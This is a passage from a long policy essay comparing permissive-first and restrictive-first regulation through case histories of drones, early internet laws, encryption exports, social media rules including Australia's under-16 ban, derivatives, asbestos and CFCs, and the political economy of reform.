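In March 2016, five months before Part 107 took effect, the economist Eli Dourado asked a Senate committee for "permissionless innovation" in drones, meaning that people should be free to try new uses without asking first (Dourado, 2016, *Creating an Environment of Permissionless Innovation for Unmanned Aircraft*). The safety record since then gives this position some support. Between 2006 and October 2024, the NTSB opened 37 investigations of drone incidents in the United States and attributed five of them to collisions with piloted aircraft. When there were three confirmed collisions, Carey reported in *NTSB Counts Three Confirmed And Three Suspected Drone Collisions* that none had caused a death or a major accident.

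Close calls are more common. Researchers tracked nearly 460,000 drone flights around Dallas-Fort Worth airport between 2018 and 2021 and found that a drone came within 500 feet of a piloted aircraft in 24 of them, or about one in 19,000, according to General Aviation News' *Researchers study near misses between airplanes and drones* (2023). Most of these encounters happened near a runway approach. An Associated Press analysis carried by The Independent found that drones accounted for 122 of the 240 near misses with passenger planes reported at the country's 30 busiest airports over a decade, and for nearly two-thirds of those in 2024.

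A long period without a disaster is only modestly reassuring. The near misses show that the danger is real, but not how often such encounters would end in a crash.

The good record also comes from regulated flights. Commercial pilots have flown light drones at low altitude, mostly in sight and away from crowds. Their experience suggests that the FAA could safely have adopted something like Part 107 much earlier, but it is not evidence that drones would have been safe without those limits.

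Hobbyists offer a better test, because they could fly throughout with few rules. Reports of near misses first appeared in the Associated Press data in 2014 and jumped in 2015, when businesses still needed exemptions. So the commercial ban did not keep drones away from airliners, and it mainly stopped the operators whom the FAA could most easily have identified and trained. People also break written limits. Flying's *Drone ‘Hot Spots’ May Create Elevated Risk for Midair Collisions* describes an FAA-commissioned study that found many drone pilots exceed the altitude limits, and the National Football League counted more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, up from about a dozen in 2017.

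Accidents also happened during the strict period. Registered operators, including police forces and universities, reported 23 accidents and 236 unsafe incidents between November 2009 and June 2014, according to a Washington Post investigation cited by the Flight Safety Foundation. In late 2013 an unauthorised drone filming an event at a Virginia speedway crashed into the spectators, causing several minor injuries. A rule against flying over crowds addresses that risk directly, whether or not the operator is paid.

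Japan opened its airspace much earlier. Around 1990, farmers there began using small unmanned helicopters, mainly to spray crops. AUVSI reports that sales at first grew by more than 20 per cent a year. Sales figures don't show whether the flights were safe, and crop spraying over open fields is easier to manage than flying in cities. Japan still had no general law on drones in April 2015, when a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand was found on the roof of the prime minister's office. Parliament then restricted flights near airports, over crowded districts and above 150 metres, and the law took effect that December.

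Japan and the United States arrived at similar basic rules within nine months of each other, Japan by tightening its rules and the United States by loosening them. Japanese farmers had by then benefited from 25 years of drone use. The incident that prompted Japan's new law did no lasting harm, partly through luck.

The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) defends the agency's step-by-step method, arguing that small early operations supplied data without disrupting other air traffic. This is a good argument for the exemptions and the limits in Part 107, but a poor one for the seven years before 2014, when businesses could hardly fly at all and so produced little of the data the FAA needed.

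### States that legislated first for the internet

Utah made a different sort of early mistake in 1995, when it passed the first American law on digital signatures. People were starting to make contracts online, and it was unclear whether courts would enforce them. The law gave an electronic signature the same force as a handwritten one if the signer used public-key cryptography and a state-licensed company certified whose key it was. In public-key cryptography, a secret key makes the signature and a matching public key lets anyone check it.

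In the 1995 digital signature act, Utah's legislators picked one technology before the market had chosen any, and only a handful of companies ever took out a licence. Most people buying things online typed a name or clicked a button instead. In 2000 Utah and Congress both passed laws that recognised electronic signatures whatever the technology. Because the 1995 act had forbidden nothing, it did little damage and nobody was in a hurry to remove it. Utah repealed it in 2006.

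In 1996, New York made it a crime to send minors sexual material online that was "harmful to minors". Georgia made it a crime that year to use a false identity online or to use another organisation's name or logo without permission. Civil liberties groups, librarians and others sued, and federal judges blocked both laws on 20 June 1997.

In the New York case, *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, Judge Loretta Preska held that the law interfered with commerce between the states. Someone in California who put up a web page could not keep New Yorkers from reading it, so New York was in effect regulating the whole country. If every state did the same, each page would be subject to 50 sets of rules. The Georgia judge found that the state's law probably violated the right to free speech, because people have good reasons to write anonymously.

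Neither judge found that the internet was safe, and Preska accepted that New York had a legitimate interest in protecting children. Six days later, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court struck down the main federal ban on indecent material online, again on free-speech grounds. These decisions lifted restrictions on the early internet far more quickly than an agency would have, but they also made it hard for legislatures to tighten the rules when the risks to children became clearer. It took until June 2025 for the Supreme Court to uphold a state law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages.

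### Encryption: from munition to ordinary software

Until the end of 1996 the United States classed most encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. The government feared that criminals and hostile governments would use it to hide from American intelligence. In practice, companies could easily export mass-market products only if they used keys of 40 bits or fewer. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to break as a 40-bit one.

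President Clinton moved export controls on commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in November 1996. Companies could then export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. Officials dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 they allowed companies to sell products with keys of any length to most foreign buyers after a single technical review.

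The FBI and the National Security Agency still thought that strong encryption would help criminals and spies. But companies in dozens of other countries were selling it by then, so American exporters were losing business to controls that didn't keep the technology from anyone. More than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to end most of the controls, and lawsuits by programmers also threatened them. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had shown that the encryption the government favored wasn't secure by breaking a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

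The export controls were still making people less safe online 15 years after officials withdrew them. To sell abroad in the 1990s, companies had built a weak "export" mode into the software that secures web connections, and many never removed it. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make browsers and websites use it.

### Singapore's automatic licence

From July 1996, Singapore's broadcasting authority gave every website an automatic "class licence" with conditions on content. Political parties and groups discussing Singaporean politics or religion online had to register, and internet providers had to block a list of about 100 sites, mostly pornographic.

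The authority promised to enforce the restrictions lightly and largely did, so businesses could operate almost as if there were none. The government wanted Singapore to become a centre for the internet industry, and it presented the blocked sites as a statement of values rather than a serious attempt to clean up the web.

But officials had kept the power to enforce the rule more strictly. In 2001 the authority told Sintercom, a forum for political discussion, to register, and its founder closed the site. In 2013 it began requiring large news websites to hold individual licences, post a deposit of S$50,000 and remove prohibited content within 24 hours. Lenient enforcement let officials loosen the rule easily and tighten it again just as easily, but it left people unsure what they could safely publish.

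### Evidence of safety or pressure

| Restriction | How it ended or eased | Time taken | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial drones | Case-by-case exemptions | 7½ years | Industry pressure, with evidence on each operation |
| US commercial drones | Replacement rule (Part 107) | 9½ years | Deadline from Congress, with a general safety argument |
| New York and Georgia speech laws | Court rulings | Under a year | Constitutional rights |
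| Utah's signature law | Repeal | 11 years | Disuse and better laws |
| US encryption exports | Replacement rules | 3 years from the 1996 order | Foreign competition |
| Singapore's licensing | Light enforcement; never repealed | Immediate | Wish to attract industry |

Evidence of safety mattered most for drones, but it mainly shaped the conditions of the new rules. The timing of those rules depended more on Congress and the industry. No official or judge in the internet cases loosened a restriction because new research had shown that the feared harm was small. The recombinant DNA guidelines, which the NIH eased largely because scientists had learned more, therefore look like an exception.

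Pressure to lift a restriction can be informative. Foreign competition in encryption showed the American government that its controls no longer worked. But an industry will lobby against a restriction whether or not the technology is safe, so its success is little evidence of how dangerous the technology is. Lobbying also helps some users more than others. The film companies that got the first drone exemptions had a trade association to organise their applications and lawyers to argue for them. A volunteer search-and-rescue team might have had a better reason to fly, but a much smaller chance of getting an exemption.

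## Social media, derivatives, chemicals and ozone: tightening after a permissive start

American businesses waited years for permission to fly drones, but anyone could start a social network, write a new kind of financial contract, insulate a building with asbestos or put CFC gas in a spray can. Governments eventually restricted all four. With CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, countries first agreed to a modest cut, then tightened it until almost all production stopped. The other restrictions came late, and with derivatives and asbestos, American law prevented regulators from acting sooner.

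### A liability shield for websites

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it moderated its message boards. Another court had earlier cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not check users' posts. Together, the rulings gave companies a legal reason to leave harmful material up.

Congress removed that reason with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed in February 1996. Under Section 230, courts can't treat a website as the publisher of what its users post, even if the site takes material down. The protection doesn't cover federal crimes or copyright. In November 1997 a federal appeals court held that the law protected America Online even though a man had complained to the company about false and damaging posts.

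The Clinton administration took a similar approach to online business in general. Its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published in July 1997, said that private companies should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions.

Section 230 exempted online platforms from part of the general liability law that normally applies to a permitted technology, so the American default was more permissive than if Congress had done nothing. It also left courts little room to tighten the rules. Congress first narrowed the exemption 22 years later, in 2018, with an exception for sex trafficking. In 2025 it required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint.

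### What the permissive years gained

A small company could let strangers post on its site without checking every message or preparing for a lawsuit over each one. Wikipedia, YouTube, review sites and many forums grew under these rules.

In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks. The median user wanted about $100 to do it, but those who stayed off reported slightly better wellbeing, so the price people ask for giving up a social network may overstate how much good it does them.

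Not all of the gain depended on the broad protection that Section 230 gave American companies. From 2000, European Union law gave hosting companies a narrower protection, which they lost if they knew about illegal content and failed to remove it. Europeans still got the same services. Most of the companies that built them were American, and Section 230 may be one reason, along with American investors and a large home market.

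Although billions of people used social media during the permissive years, outsiders learned little about its harms because the companies kept most of the data to themselves. Regulators can learn from a permissive period only if someone shares the findings with them. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research in which some teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies.

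### Platform laws in Britain and the European Union

The first credible warning about social media is hard to date because social media can cause several kinds of harm. Some of these were clear by 2018. That year, United Nations investigators reported that Facebook had helped spread hatred in Myanmar, where the army had killed thousands of Rohingya. In Britain, a 14-year-old girl died in November 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm, and a coroner later found that the material had contributed to her death.

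The British government published a plan for regulation in April 2019, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. Platforms had to start dealing with illegal content in March 2025 and protecting children from other harmful material that July. The regulator can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020. It became law in October 2022 and applied to the largest platforms from August 2023. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create and pay for outside audits. They must also give approved researchers access to data, which addresses the lack of independent evidence. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act.

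Counting from 2017 or 2018, Britain took about seven years to put duties into force and the EU about five. Neither had to wait for a single catastrophe, but by then the companies they were regulating had billions of users and plenty of money for lobbying and litigation.

### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia went further and replaced a permissive default for children with a strict one. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail face fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and their parents face no penalty.

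Parliament passed the law in November 2024 on incomplete evidence. An editorial, *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), cites a government-commissioned study in which 96 per cent of children aged 10 to 15 used social media. About 70 per cent of those users had seen harmful content, and about 14 per cent had experienced grooming behaviour. These figures show that many children were exposed to harm, but not how much of it a ban would prevent. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

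The companies acted quickly at first, removing access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Fewer children than that were affected, because many had several accounts.

Surveys of children show a much smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the ban and again about three months after it began.

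| Survey measure | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child agrees that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware that the child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities, and 65.4 per cent thought the ban had not affected them. Some activity moved elsewhere. More children used Pinterest, which the ban did not cover, and children used messaging services and played video games more often.

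Many children kept their accounts without needing to evade the ban. About half of those who still had an account said this was because the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said that it had misjudged their age. But 37 per cent had listed their age as 16 or over. These results are better evidence of poor enforcement than of whether keeping children off social media would help them. The fall in parents' awareness is still harmful if it means that children who stay online are hiding their use.

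Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents over a similar period. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. The researchers compared adolescents just below the age limit with those just above it, because the two groups should be alike except that the ban applies only to the younger one. They found no clear difference in daily use or time spent.

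The study behind that result could easily have missed a modest effect, because Barnes and colleagues had planned it to detect a very large one, with daily use falling from 90 to 45 per cent at the age limit. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. The design would also miss any effect on 16-year-olds whose younger friends had left a platform.

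The Australian government responded to the weak results by tightening further. By March 2026, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (eSafety, 2026). In June the government announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand documents from companies and their age-checking suppliers (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). In October, *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Australia was about to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube.

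The courts could still strike down the ban. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that the High Court began hearing two challenges on 3 November, one from a rights group and one from Reddit. Both argue that the law interferes with political communication. If the ban survives, the government must begin a review within two years of its start, and eSafety plans further surveys before then.

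Other countries have not waited for those results. Barnes and colleagues report that the British government announced a similar plan in June 2026 and that France's National Assembly has voted to bar under-15s. Governments that were slow to regulate social media may now be copying a restriction before anyone knows whether it works. Researchers could have learned more if some of these governments had tried a different measure, such as limits on addictive design, to compare with it.

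### Derivatives: a warning, then a law against acting on it

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. Banks and companies arrange over-the-counter derivatives privately instead of trading them on an exchange. Most are swaps, in which two parties agree to exchange payments. In the 1990s American regulators largely left these contracts alone, reasoning that large institutions could protect themselves.

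The derivatives market was already huge when the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), began to reconsider. *Lessons Learned?*, a case study of the dispute, puts the market's notional value at $29 trillion in May 1998. Notional value is the amount on which the parties calculate their payments, and is far larger than what they stand to lose.

In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a "concept release" issued that month, the CFTC asked the public whether the existing rules still suited the market, but did not propose new ones. According to *Lessons Learned?*, other regulators and the Clinton administration reacted within hours. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan were among those who opposed the release.

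They had some reason to worry. American law generally required futures contracts to trade on an exchange. If the CFTC decided that swaps were futures, courts might refuse to enforce trillions of dollars of existing contracts. Officials also feared losing business. POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes notes from an April 1998 meeting that record a concern that the market "could flee to London".

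The CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, soon faced attempts to take away the agency's powers. In July 1998, she told a House committee that a pending bill would prevent the CFTC from acting in an emergency in part of the market (Born 1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*).

Such an emergency came two months later, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with very large derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded 14 financial firms to put $3.6 billion into the fund. This was the kind of smaller accident that should make a permissive start safer by prompting new rules, but in October 1998 Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from writing any on swaps. In November 1999 a group of senior regulators recommended that Congress permanently exempt most of the market, and Congress did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000.

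The act removed most swaps between large institutions from the CFTC's authority, left the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with little power over them beyond policing fraud, and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied. In terms of the two-period example, the act sharply reduced t, the chance that regulators tighten a permissive rule in time, because agencies that learned of a danger would need a new statute to do much about it.

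Congress could have settled the legal doubts by declaring existing contracts enforceable while still letting the CFTC regulate future ones.

The notional value of the global over-the-counter derivatives market grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to more than $670 trillion in June 2008. One fast-growing product was the credit default swap, in which the seller agrees to pay if a borrower defaults. The insurer AIG had sold this protection on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, much of it linked to American mortgages. When the mortgages went bad in 2008, AIG could not supply the collateral it owed, and the government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it.

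The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 gave the agencies the powers they had lacked. It required standardised swaps to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both, and it required the parties to report their trades. The first clearing requirements took effect in March 2013, but dealers in the swaps overseen by the SEC did not have to register until late 2021.

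Experts disagree about how much damage the 2000 act did. In 2011 the majority of the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called it a turning point on the way to the crisis, while the four dissenting members mostly blamed other causes, such as the housing bubble and federal housing policy. Most swaps concerned interest rates and caused little trouble. Born had warned about a lack of oversight but did not predict the mortgage losses, so a CFTC with full powers might have missed them too. But it would have had a chance to see AIG's positions and demand more collateral.

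The contracts were easy to bring under new rules because old ones expire and traders replace them, but the consequences of the crisis were harder to reverse. American unemployment reached 10 per cent in October 2009, and millions of households lost their homes.

### Sixty thousand chemicals already on the market

The United States had no general law on industrial chemicals until the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Under the act, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days beforehand. The act grandfathered roughly 60,000 existing chemicals, which could stay on the market without review.

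The EPA could restrict an existing chemical if it posed an "unreasonable risk", but to make a company test one, the agency first had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. Companies had little reason to run tests voluntarily, because bad results could lead to restrictions. In the act's first 40 years the EPA required testing for only about 200 of the grandfathered chemicals and restricted five.

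Asbestos became the decisive test because the evidence against it was overwhelming. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear warning to 1898. Britain limited asbestos dust in factories in 1931. By the 1960s researchers had linked the fibres to lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer that is nearly always fatal. The United States set its first national limit on workers' exposure in 1971.

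In July 1989, after ten years of preparation, the EPA issued a ban that would have removed about 94 per cent of asbestos products from the market in stages by 1997. The agency estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives over 13 years, not counting benefits it could not quantify, and cost $450 million to $800 million.

In October 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but the 1976 act required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that gave adequate protection. The EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not properly examined the options in between, such as warning labels or tighter workplace controls. The judges also objected to the cost of particular bans, which for asbestos pipe was between $43 million and $76 million per life saved.

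That was a reasonable objection to banning asbestos pipe, but the ruling had a much wider effect. If the EPA had to analyse every less restrictive option before it could ban asbestos, it would struggle to restrict chemicals with weaker evidence against them. It did not use this power on another existing chemical for the next 25 years.

American consumption of asbestos fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by 2020. Lawsuits by sick workers made asbestos ruinously expensive for companies, and workplace rules and public fear accounted for much of the remaining decline. Liability law partly made up for the regulator's weakness, but it works poorly for diseases that develop slowly, because many other people have already inhaled the dust by the time a victim can sue.

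Congress reformed the act in June 2016. The EPA no longer has to show that a restriction is the least burdensome option. It must now decide whether a chemical is dangerous without considering cost, and it must review existing chemicals on a schedule. It can also order tests more easily. Asbestos was among the first ten chemicals it examined.

The resulting rule, issued in March 2024, bans chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Some chlorine plants have up to 12 years to replace the equipment that uses it. Companies that considered the rule too strict and campaigners who considered it too weak both challenged it in court. In June 2025 the EPA told the appeals court that it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan in July, leaving the rule in force while the litigation continued.

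The ban does nothing about asbestos that builders installed decades ago. Mesothelioma can take 40 years or more to appear, so people will keep dying of past exposure long after the last sale. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected many thousands of such deaths in Europe over the following 50 years and called them unstoppable.

### Ozone: a partial cut that kept getting tighter

CFCs came into use around 1930 as coolants for refrigerators. They were cheap, and they looked much safer than the gases they replaced because they did not burn and were not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break up and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

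In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans under its new chemicals act, and a few other countries also banned them. Substitute propellants already existed and were often cheaper. But manufacturers kept finding other uses for CFCs, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level.

The evidence that CFCs seriously threatened the ozone layer weakened in the early 1980s. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent. A government that adjusted its rules to the latest forecast would have had good grounds to relax them.

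In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. None of the forecasts had predicted this, because they left out chemical reactions on the surface of ice clouds.

Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The treaty froze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and required countries to halve both by the end of the 1990s. It also froze three related gases used in fire extinguishers. These limits would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising.

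But the treaty did include a process for tightening it. Expert panels had to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, starting in 1990. Members could then use an "adjustment" to speed up the cuts for any gas already on the list. They try to agree unanimously, but a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries is enough. An adjustment binds every member after about six months, without national ratification. Adding a new gas takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

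Evidence that CFCs were responsible arrived within months, and the members used the procedure as soon as they could. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Members also restricted other gases, including some of the first substitutes for CFCs, which still damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did.

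### Why tightening worked for ozone

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Governments could monitor a small number of factories instead of millions of refrigerators. The producers also had the skills to make the replacements, so a ban would end their CFC sales but open a new market to them, which makers of asbestos products could not expect.

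Not all substitutes were ready in 1987. DuPont had reduced its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and revived it when a treaty became likely. The first partial cut therefore helped produce the technology that made a full phase-out affordable. If countries had waited for cheap substitutes before regulating, they might have waited much longer.

Ozone-depleting chemicals were also unusually easy to measure. Countries reported how much they produced and used, and scientists could check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within about two years emissions had fallen again. No similar test can measure from a distance how much risk is building up in private derivatives contracts.

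It also helped that from 1990 a fund paid developing countries for the extra cost of switching, and that members restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out. Eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

The world has phased out about 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The gases last for decades in the atmosphere, so a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone over Antarctica would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066. The European Environment Agency expected the thinner layer to cause thousands of extra skin cancers in the meantime.

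Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have developed similar gases containing bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. Under the same permissive policy, a catastrophic ozone hole might then have opened over the whole planet by the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

### From first warning to binding rule

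| Case | First credible warning | Binding rule | Years | What prompted the rule | Harm that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, Britain | 2017 | Duties in force, 2025 | 7 | A child's death and leaked research | Harm to young users; dominant companies |
| Derivatives, US | 1998 | Statute, 2010; first clearing, 2013 | 12–15 | Financial crisis | Lost jobs, homes and savings |
| Asbestos, US | 1898 | Workplace limit, 1971; ban, 2024 | 73–126 | Accumulating deaths and, for the ban, a new statute | Cancers for decades; old asbestos in buildings |
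| CFCs, worldwide | 1974 | Protocol in force, 1989 | 15 | A theory, then the ozone hole | Thinner ozone until the 2060s; skin cancers |

Counting from 1898 overstates the delay in regulating asbestos, because that year's warning concerned lung damage from dust, and a regulator at the time could not have known about mesothelioma. Even counted from the 1960s, when the cancer evidence was strong, the American ban took about 60 years.

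Congress passed Dodd-Frank 12 years after the warning about derivatives, and the damage came from the delay before the crisis. Counting only from the crisis can mislead because it leaves out that delay and shows only that the act passed less than two years after the worst of the crisis, which is fast for such a large law.

In each case people had useful information well before the binding rule, so better science alone would not have prevented the delay. Staff at both the CFTC and the EPA wanted to act, but the CFTC lost its authority and the EPA could not meet the legal test for using its own. The Montreal Protocol let its members act on new evidence without negotiating another treaty, which also made a weak first agreement easier to accept because nobody had to treat it as final.

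### What "Late lessons" found about late action

The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* contain the largest collection of such histories. The first has 14 case studies in which specialists traced hazards, including asbestos, CFCs, radiation and overfishing, back to their early warnings. The second, published in 2013, added older disasters, such as leaded petrol and mercury poisoning in Japan, and disputed risks, such as mobile phones and genetically modified crops.

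In the preface to the first volume, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then head of the European Environment Agency, wrote that false confidence that there was no harm did much to delay action in most of the 14 cases. A lack of political will seemed to him to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. Prevention immediately costs identifiable companies money, whereas the harm from doing nothing comes later and is spread across many people. The agency's *Conclusions* concede that some of the harm could not have been foreseen, but say that governments ignored even "loud and late" warnings. The histories of asbestos and derivatives fit this account well.

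The method makes early warnings look more reliable than they were. A specialist who starts with a known disaster and searches backwards will usually find somebody who predicted it. To judge whether governments should have listened, one must also examine the warnings of disasters that never happened.

The agency's own study of false alarms includes cases in which waiting was the right choice. Hansen and Tickner put several of their 88 cases in a category of "unregulated alarms", in which people raised a fear but no government restricted anything. Examples include claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Hansen and Tickner rightly do not count these as excessive regulation, but any fair account of how permissive-first regulation performs should include them.

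An opinion piece on Cambridge Network, a British business site, complains that this exclusion hides the alarms that environmental campaigners spread. That is a poor objection to a study of regulation. Its better objection is that the researchers rely on their own judgement to decide whether there is high confidence that an activity was harmless.

Only four of 88 alleged false alarms were confirmed, which Hansen and Tickner attribute partly to deliberate strategy. Some companies have recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on evidence against their products and to allege over-regulation. Hansen and Tickner cite acid rain as a real hazard that was dismissed as a false alarm. Critics had called it almost harmless, but by 1996 an American government programme had found that it was damaging high-altitude forests in the eastern United States.

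They also found that the four confirmed false alarms did mainly economic harm. The exception was the American response to swine flu in 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Some of them died from side effects, though far fewer than died because of late action on asbestos.

The comparison may still understate the harm from false alarms. Irradiation kills bacteria in food, so restricting it probably led to some illnesses it would have prevented, and those illnesses are much harder to count than deaths from mesothelioma.

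## Why the first rule tends to last

Governments often keep a rule for years after they have good evidence that it is wrong. In the two-period example, r is the chance that regulators loosen a needlessly strict rule and t is the chance that they tighten a dangerously permissive one, so both are below 1. Some causes of delay lower both, while others mainly lower one. This matters because slow correction favours one order of regulation only if r and t differ.

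### Not knowing who will gain

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that rational voters can reject a change that would benefit most of them. This can happen even when they know its total costs and benefits, because they don't know whether they personally will gain.

Suppose a reform would make 60 out of 100 voters better off by one unit each and the other 40 worse off by one unit each. Forty voters already know that they will gain. The remaining 60 know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each of them expects

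(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −1/3

and votes against it. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although it would have benefited a majority.

Uncertainty can also produce the opposite mistake. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, everyone expects to gain from a reform that leaves 70 per cent of people slightly worse off. But once the reform is in force, people find out how it affects them and can repeal it. If they reject a reform, they learn nothing new and have no reason to vote differently next time. This difference creates a bias towards the existing rule.

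The bias protects both strict and permissive rules. Few people know that they would have made a living from an illegal technology if it had been allowed. The makers of a legal chemical know what a ban would cost them, but nobody knows which people the ban would save from cancer 30 years later.

A government could promise to compensate the losers, but Fernandez and Rodrik point out that the winning majority would have an incentive to break the promise once the reform passed. A temporary trial would reveal who gains. However, people may not think it worth retraining or investing for a change they expect to be temporary, so they may vote against a trial of a reform they would have accepted as permanent.

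Rejection is less final in practice than in the model. In local referendums on land conservation, municipalities that narrowly rejected a measure later passed about 0.28 more measures, on average, than those that had narrowly approved one. Reforms that pass may also be safer from repeal than the model suggests. A comment by the economist Antonio Ciccone, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), argues that people move into the activities that a reform makes more profitable and then vote to keep it. This could explain why business owners in South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed free trade until authoritarian governments imposed it, then became its strongest defenders.

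### Blame for deaths that people can see

A drug regulator can cause deaths by approving a dangerous drug or by delaying a useful one. The families of people killed by an approved drug can complain to newspapers and sue. Most people who die waiting for a drug never learn that it might have saved them. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration, said that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise the agency for approving drugs, but that he could not find one about a failure to approve a drug.

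Public attention seems to affect how fast the FDA approves drugs. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied 450 drugs that the agency reviewed between 1977 and 2000, and found that approval came faster when the disease a drug treated had more media coverage or a wealthier patient organisation.

The excess caution varies widely by disease. The FDA normally accepts a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass a trial. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated which threshold would minimise the total harm to patients from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few good treatments, it was between 24 and 28 per cent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient.

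Faster reviews also appear to have saved more years of life than they took. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved during the period and later withdrawn as unsafe had taken at most 56,000. These studies measure the harm from delay, but not how much of that harm came from fear of blame rather than from other causes of delay, such as a shortage of staff.

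AIDS activists showed that regulators can also come under pressure for acting too slowly. In October 1988 more than a thousand activists protested at the FDA's headquarters. Later that month the agency issued rules, which it had been working on before the protest, to get drugs for life-threatening illnesses to patients faster. In 1992 it began approving some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as blood test results, and in 1996 it approved the HIV drug indinavir in 42 days. AIDS patients were unusual because they were well organised and knew which drugs they were waiting for.

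Blame mainly makes rules harder to loosen. It can make them easier to tighten after a visible disaster, as when the birth defects caused by thalidomide led Congress to pass a stricter drug law in 1962. It does less to bring about tightening before a disaster, because when a product needs no approval, no official can be blamed for approving it.

### Industries that depend on the rule

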